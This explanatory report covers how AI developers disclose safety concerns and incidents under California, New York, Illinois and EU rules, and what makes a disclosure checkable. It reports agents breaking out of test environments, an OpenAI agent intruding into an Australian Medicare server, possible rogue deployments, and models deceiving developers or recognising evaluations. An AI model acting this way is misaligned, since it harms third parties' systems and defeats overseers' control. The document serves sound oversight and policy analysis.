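# Disclosure of safety concerns by AI developers to external reviewers and auditors

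## Who discloses safety concerns, and to whom

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and monitor how they behave in use. They usually learn of a safety problem before anyone else. Disclosing safety concerns means sharing what they learn with the public, government agencies, and independent experts who examine the company's evidence. Some disclosure is required by law and some is voluntary. Most of the arrangements are recent. California enacted its disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025, and Anthropic began giving one outside team access similar to an employee's in October 2026.

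### Concerns, incidents and breaches of policy

A safety concern is a stated reason to think that a model, a safeguard or a company practice may lead to serious harm, whether or not harm has occurred. It has to be stated so that others can examine it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two typical concerns among its limitations: the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Neither describes anything that has gone wrong, but both are reasons for doubt, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

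An incident is something that has already happened, such as the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which several AI agents worked together. The legal term "critical safety incident" is narrower. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it covers four kinds of event, three of which involve death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model must have actually done this, so a researcher's well-argued fear that it could is a concern and not yet an incident.

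A breach of policy may be harmless. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it manages catastrophic risks. In the October 2024 entry, the company admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all the lapses it found posed minimal risk. The delay was a breach but hardly a safety concern. The missing techniques were arguably both, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), distinguishes between the two by committing the company to notify its board promptly when a report of noncompliance is substantiated and involves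 a material safety risk.

"Serious harm" has no agreed measure. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy also uses the term "catastrophic risk", for dangers such as existential threats, but gives no numerical threshold.

### The main actors

- State agencies receive filings under state law. In California this is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES.
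- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and it also gives the AI Office technical help.
- Anthropic develops the Claude models and publishes periodic risk reports under its own policy.
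- OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the GPT models, and in November 2026 it named four outside assessors, METR among them.

### What each audience receives

The public gets documents that the developer has written and edited. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, the tests it underwent and its safeguards. A risk report assesses the company's models together as of a given date. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report sets out the dangers the company considered, the evidence, the safeguards, and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. SB 53 has made some of this disclosure compulsory. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A system card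 that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

Regulators receive confidential filings. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists two kinds for its secure portal. One is reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public may also submit. The other is periodic summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Both are exempt from California's public records law. These filings can contain little detail. The incident form calls for a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the risk filing summarizes the developer's own assessment without the underlying evidence.

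External reviewers often see far more than the regulator does. When METR examined one section of an Anthropic risk report, it read a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text. It also had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Reviewers may also get access to models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the model's raw reasoning. An OpenAI announcement a year later, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

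Reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, and the developer usually decides what they can access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, even the METR team with employee-level access at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research, one of its assessors, may speak to.

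An auditor is an external reviewer who checks a company against a stated standard or law. Under Anthropic's policy, outside experts review and comment on the reasoning in its risk reports. About once a year, a third party is also to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, which is closer to an audit.

### Why disclosure is needed

The developer holds the evidence about its models' safety, including test results, logs of what the models did and details of how it trained them. Until recently it had little obligation to share any of this. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. California State Assembly staff cited the letter that year in their analysis of SB 1047, a bill on the same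 subject.

When a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it and publish the results, which makes up for some of what its developer does not disclose. Outsiders cannot do this when a model runs only inside the company, and some of the most serious concerns are about such models. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term danger of sabotage by AI comes mainly from systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. In early 2026, METR examined this kind of use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using internal models and non-public information that the four companies supplied. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running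 without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would not be enough for developers to publish more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and a layperson could not interpret them anyway. It adds that public documents rarely let a reader work out the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Anthropic agrees at least about confidentiality. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so their independence is very important.

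### The 2024 proposal and what came of it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) outlines much of the present system. It starts from a gap in existing records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, already held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harms from systems in use, which are called incidents here. The database did not track concerns, which include anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses (harms that could have happened but did not).

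Under a proposal called differential disclosure, AI developers would share information according to who needs it. Only governments would receive details of a model's development, such as its architecture, computing power and training data. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that contributed reports of their own. An incident report could then describe a hazardous use of a model without revealing to competitors how the company had built it.

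A developer that reports a problem may damage its reputation, expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits, and it may be reluctant to go first while competitors stay silent. A duty to disclose test results could also discourage rigorous testing. This last objection is the most awkward because the duty would then reduce the knowledge it was meant to spread. One proposal acknowledges these objections and suggests anonymous reports, legal protection for companies that take part, and a bond that developers would pay on joining and get back in stages for good-faith participation. It also includes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

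| Element of the proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments go to government | Law in California, as summaries |
| Incident reports go to government, near misses included | Law in California for critical safety incidents; most near misses fall outside the definition |
| Details of training runs go to government | Not among the filings that SB 53 requires |
| Independent experts see safety-critical information | Voluntary practice, through METR and other reviewers |
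| Developers that contribute reports receive those of others | No such exchange under SB 53 |
| Anonymous reporting | In part: from January 2027 Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents |
| Penalties for misreporting | Law in California, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Legal protection for those who take part | Still a recommendation: Brundage and colleagues called in January 2026 for safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing |

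Kolt and colleagues proposed that independent experts work within a common framework and advise governments on what developers should report. In practice, each developer picks its own reviewers and negotiates terms with them. Brundage and colleagues observe that these terms are typically set in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Several companies have since pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is perhaps the closest they have come to the collective commitment proposed in 2024.

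Kolt and colleagues also left open whether developers should report on a fixed schedule or when a model's capabilities rise. Both triggers are now in use. California expects summaries on internal use every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Besides its regular reports, Anthropic has committed to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed.

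### What makes a concern a preserved one

A concern can reach the right person and still be lost a year later, when someone wants to know whether the company was warned. A concern is preserved if the developer or reviewer has recorded it in a way that meets three tests: a later reviewer can find it, see what was known at the time, and check it.

Someone who was not there when a safety concern was raised, and does not know whom to ask, should be able to find a record of it. METR's 2026 pilot had a weakness here, which METR disclosed, because any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers of the public report therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew, or what METR had learned about it.

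The record carries a date, without which nobody could distinguish what a developer knew beforehand from what it worked out afterwards. Anthropic's risk reports have a coverage date, which must be no more than 30 days before publication. When METR (2026) revised its review of one such report, it published the original and updated versions together, with an appendix on the differences, which lets readers trace how its judgment changed.

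A later reviewer must be able to check the record, which requires the grounds for the concern or at least a way to reach them. This is the hardest test to pass, since the grounds are often what a developer most wants to keep private. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep for five years whatever they cut from the documents it makes them publish. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, outside assessors criticised its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so anyone can now compare its reasons with what happened later.

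A developer with a safety concern would naturally start by deciding, under the law or its own policy, whether to report it. It would then write the report, redact it for each audience that should not see the whole, and keep the full version with its date and evidence. Finally, it would have the concern reviewed, preferably by someone outside the company, because until then the developer has been judging its own case.

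## Which concerns the law requires developers to report, and how fast

As of late 2026, developers do not have to file an incident report with a government for most safety problems they find in their models. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical lists of reportable events, and almost everything on them involves death, injury or damage on a very large scale. The European Union's AI Act also ties incident reports to actual harm. Concerns about possible harm reach regulators more slowly, through periodic risk summaries and the reports developers file when they put a model on the market.

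### Which companies the laws cover

According to AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must submit summaries of risk from internal use. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under it.

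Developers do not have to report incidents with models trained with less computing power, however capable the models are, but California encourages them to. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 2027, and every year after, on whether these definitions still cover the right models and companies.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also follows California closely. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The RAISE Act takes effect on the same day.

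The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The Act states most duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

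| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | As in California, for models with a link to the state | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
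| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Under the Code, awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code |
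| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Reports due without an incident | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Model report by the time of release, then updates |
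| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under the three state laws, a developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their alteration or removal, only if this leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to file an incident report until the theft had led to someone's injury or death. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that also includes damage to property or its loss, but that definition does not govern what the company itself must report.

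Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has "materialized". To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. Developers may leave out risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

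If a model carried out a cyberattack by itself and did ten thousand dollars of damage, the developer would not have to report it under the ordinary meaning of the law's words. On that reading, a risk of catastrophe materializes only when the catastrophe happens. A regulator could read the words more broadly, so that lesser harm from the same conduct is enough, but then there would have been little reason to list injuries from loss of control as a separate event.

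Loss of control has a much lower reporting threshold, since one injured person is enough. None of the three laws defines the term, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that the developer could have stopped at any moment but was not watching.

The only reportable event that requires no harm is deception of the developer. Several conditions have to hold together:

- The model used deceptive techniques. One that openly ignores an instruction has not done so.
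- It used them against its own developer. Deceiving a customer, or the operator of some outside website, does not count.
- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour.
- The manner of it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations makes some sense, because developers might run fewer tests of this kind if they had to report every successful one. But it also excludes much of the early evidence, since developers look for deception mainly by testing for it. The condition about increased risk depends on a judgment that the developer is the first to make.

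Europe's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It has no threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out. The silent theft that would go unreported in all three states is therefore reportable in Europe within days. But a model that deceives its developer and harms nobody may be reportable in California and not in Europe.

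### When the clock starts

New York and Illinois give developers less time to report than California does, 72 hours rather than 15 days, and their clocks can also start earlier. California's clock starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the clock starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or, if sooner, when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

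Suppose that on a Monday a company's staff find logs suggesting that a model lied to them to get around a control. If the logs support a reasonable belief that this happened, New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday. California's SB 53 does not specify how certain a company must be before it has "discovered" an incident, so the company could argue that it has only a suspicion, spend two weeks confirming it, and count the 15 days from then.

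Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms, which gave companies 15 days to report and required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. New York's legislators fought for the 72-hour limit and the reasonable-belief test, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as a significant reversal in a bill that they otherwise had to weaken. Even so, the developer must believe that an incident has already occurred. A reasonable belief that one is likely does not trigger a reporting deadline in any of the three states.

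All three set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be the police. This rule, too, applies only after such an incident has occurred.

The EU's Code of Practice sets its deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The American states leave follow-up to the developer, which "may" file an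 amended report if it learns more. In California, a company could send Cal OES a report of a few sentences on the fifteenth day and would not have to send anything further unless the state asked.

### Reports that do not wait for an incident

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raises the concern that the company's models might recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This concern involves no injury, no stolen weights, and no model that has demonstrably deceived its developer outside a test. Neither the EU nor any state requires an incident report on it, but a regulator could still learn of it because other duties apply.

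The most direct of these is the summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, which is normally due every three months. In California, a developer can change that schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois it needs the agency's agreement. If Anthropic's assessment of internal use discusses the concern about evaluations, the summary should mention it.

The duty to send summaries covers only assessments that exist, so a developer that had assessed nothing would have nothing to send. But each state also requires large developers to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. A developer whose framework promises an assessment therefore breaks the law if it skips one. In Illinois, the framework duty begins in January 2028, a year after the duty to send summaries, which applies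 from January 2027 because its clause has no start date of its own.

A concern about a model that is about to go on sale can also be disclosed in the risk summaries of a large developer's transparency report. California, New York and Illinois all ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew of a serious concern and published reassurances anyway would be taking a legal risk, although the ban does not require developers to volunteer concerns. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a catastrophic danger may report it to the Attorney General, with protections that differ by state.

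In Europe, signatories of the Code report risks that have not yet caused harm in a model report, which is separate from a serious-incident report and comes earlier. They send it to the AI Office by the time they place a model on the market. It describes the model, how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it later has reason to think that this justification no longer holds, and the Code lists near misses among the possible reasons. For a company's most capable models on the market, updates are due at least every six months. None of the American laws has a close equivalent, because the summaries they require are due on a schedule rather than when a developer's safety justification no longer holds.

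The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they largely leave out models that a company runs only for its own researchers. The American summaries were designed to cover those models. A developer that operates in both the US and Europe therefore reports on its internal models to US state agencies and on its released models to the EU, and no single regulator is sure to see both sets of reports.

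*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage their own risks and in return gets evidence for later policy. The report urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The bargain works poorly if the most informative events fall below the reporting threshold, as several did in the summer of 2026.

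### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the usual public safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

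Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. After the Hugging Face hack in July, the company's security team began reviewing billions of past agent runs, and it had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). By then the government was counting 84 days between the breach and the email, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), which dates the breach to 18 June, US time.

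**California.** SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is a large frontier developer. Assuming that the internal model was above the computing threshold, the case turns on the definition of an incident:

- Nobody stole or altered the model's weights.
- The agent's conduct resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage came nowhere near a billion dollars.
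- OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody died or suffered an injury.
- The agent got around the security of Services Australia. There is no sign in the published accounts that it deceived OpenAI.

The exception for evaluations would not have applied to OpenAI's test, which measured research ability and was not designed to elicit deception. OpenAI did not need the exception, because the breach does not meet the definition for other reasons.

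California took the same view when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of their controls, had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach might not have met this test either, but the question would have been whether it increased risk, not whether it caused injuries.

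The New York and Illinois laws were not in force, but the result would have been the same if they had been, because they share California's definition. New York's act might also have excluded the model because it covers only models with some connection to the state, and an unreleased model in an internal test may have none.

The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, is the closest match to what happened. But OpenAI had not released the model, so it was not on the European market, and the server was in Australia. Unauthorized access to aggregate statistics is also probably not "serious".

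No regime's incident rules clearly covered the case, so comparing the delay with their deadlines is hypothetical. If the clock had started on 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have run out on 15 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI's email came 29 days after the security team's record, about twice the longer limit and nearly ten times the shorter one. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That explanation might help under California's discovery rule, but it would help little in New York or Illinois, where the clock runs from a reasonable belief and a company has to validate the facts after it reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted much the same principle at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI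 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

Reporting deadlines also would not have shortened the larger part of the delay, because all of these laws count from when the company learns of a problem. The agent got in 54 days before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach. A developer that does not monitor its agents can remain unaware of a breach indefinitely without missing a deadline.

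A report would not have gone to Australia either. The state laws send incident reports to state agencies and do not require a developer to tell the victim. Cal OES may share a report with the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments. New York's office has wider discretion and may share reports with "other governmental entities". The quarterly summary requirement fits the breach best, because the model was in internal use and its behaviour bears on whether such models can evade control. But a summary would have gone only to Cal OES, in confidence, and only if OpenAI had assessed what the breach implied for catastrophic risk.

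### What OpenAI now reports voluntarily

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this is because OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", for security reasons, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". There is a decent case for delaying public disclosure, since publishing details of a server vulnerability before the owner has fixed it invites others to exploit it. But this does not explain a month's delay in telling the owner.

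Fortune reported in October that the list had grown to 19 cases by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. It is a far fuller record of near misses than state law requires, but it depends entirely on OpenAI's willingness to continue it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions, which involved several Australian government websites, and for how it had responded. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing agent tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere.

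OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address delays like the weeks in which nobody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. The requirement would also apply to other developers, such as Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations. But unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect such a breach at once and still not have to file an incident report with the state.

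New York could narrow the gap without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets the office that administers it adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements if these would help safety and transparency.

### Enforcement

Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, and California's SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to seek its civil penalty. Of the three states, only California has reporting duties in force before January 2027.

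ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Medicare case gives this some support. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI told Services Australia and the prime minister then announced it. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but not those from the public. Illinois will add a yearly independent audit in 2028, which should make an unreported incident harder to hide.

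The American fines are small for large frontier developers, which by definition have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, at least 15 times as much for the same company. The American laws probably rely more on embarrassment than on fines, which limits their effect where the filings are confidential.

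Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. It has relied on older legislation to respond to the Medicare breach. A taskforce is considering whether OpenAI's agent committed, or caused the company to commit, an offence under Australia's computer crime laws, and the government has sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Any country whose systems an agent enters can use its computer crime laws this way, regardless of the AI laws where the developer is based. However, this approach punishes only the intrusion, not a developer's failure to report it.

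### Proposals in Congress

Each of the three states lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has recognised as at least equivalent, though New York would still want copies of the reports. No federal law on frontier AI exists yet, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would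 put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a concern without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the Medicare breach well. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

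## How specific a disclosure must be

An outsider can check a report only if it makes claims specific enough to be proven wrong. The laws set deadlines and specify who receives the reports, but they leave most of the detail to the developer, and the more demanding standards are voluntary.

### What the rules require

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 does not specify what a developer's summaries of risk from internal use should disclose about its internal models. One company could file a paragraph about its models and another could file fifty pages about similar ones, and both would probably comply.

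Charnock and colleagues propose questions with measurable answers. In the month before publication, what share of the computing used to run models inside the company went, on average, to its internal models? Do agents usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review? A regulator could compare the answers across companies and from quarter to quarter, which it can't do with a statement that oversight is strong.

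The EU Code's model report has to include more of the developer's reasoning, because the developer must justify accepting the remaining risk. Signatories must also describe their security measures and their past and expected uses of the model, including building, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues find the Code as unspecific as SB 53 about internal models, but the required justification at least gives the AI Office reasoning it can dispute.

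Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a fuller list of contents. In section 3.3 the company commits to including the following in each risk report:

- how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and the specific ways in which its models might cause them
- test results and other evidence for each model covered
- the safeguards in place for each model, and how well they work
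- the absolute risk that remains for each threat, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it
- changes in its safeguards since the last report, and goals it missed

If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because competitors' models pose similar risks, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs. In early November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its models.

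Section 3.3 covers the right subjects but does not specify how much detail to give. It sets no minimum sample size and does not require Anthropic to publish the questions or tasks behind a result. The policy commits the company to being "direct, candid, and informative" and to investigating the case for risk. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, finds that the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

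### The IAPS guide

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a single template for the Californian, New York and European rules. The guide, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that developers build a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe.

The case has to cover both the threat that an AI model takes harmful actions on its own initiative and the threat that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the developer examines whether the model or person has the means to cause harm, a motive to do so, and an opportunity to do it undetected.

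| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts on its own | Scores on research and software tasks; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; logs of past misbehaviour | Permissions; monitoring; results of deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Insider misuses a model | Extra help with weapons compared with public models; resistance to tricks that get round its refusals | Staff vetting; past security violations | Number of people with each kind of access; logging; security tests |

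Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tries to break its own controls. In the long run, they expect motive to become the most important factor, though it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

The guide is less demanding than Anthropic's policy on one point. It allows a developer to argue that using a model internally adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems, whereas Anthropic has to state the absolute risk. If public models were already dangerous, a slightly more dangerous internal model could look acceptable by the guide's measure but alarming by Anthropic's, so a report that calls a risk "low" should state which measure it uses.

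### The parts of a checkable disclosure

The guide mostly tells a developer which subjects to cover. For a reviewer to check what the developer writes about any one of them, the disclosure needs seven parts:

- The claim, narrow enough to dispute by itself. Anthropic divided the case on misaligned models in its August 2026 risk report into eight numbered claims. A critic can accept the first, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and still reject the later ones about safeguards.
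- The exact model, and the date on which the claim held.
- The evidence, with the number of runs, tasks or people behind each result.
- The test conditions. Delaney and colleagues recommend a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model act as an agent.
- The safeguards that were active during the test, and those that protect the model in use.
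- The remaining doubt, including the strongest arguments against the developer's own conclusion. The guide also recommends explaining any omitted evidence, since a reader otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.
- The finding that would change the conclusion.

Two Anthropic documents from November 2026, which Zinner (2026) compares in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, show why a disclosure must specify the model and date. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research. In a stock-market filing the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the card concerns one model and the filing rests on what Anthropic expects from future ones, but without those details one of them would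 look false.

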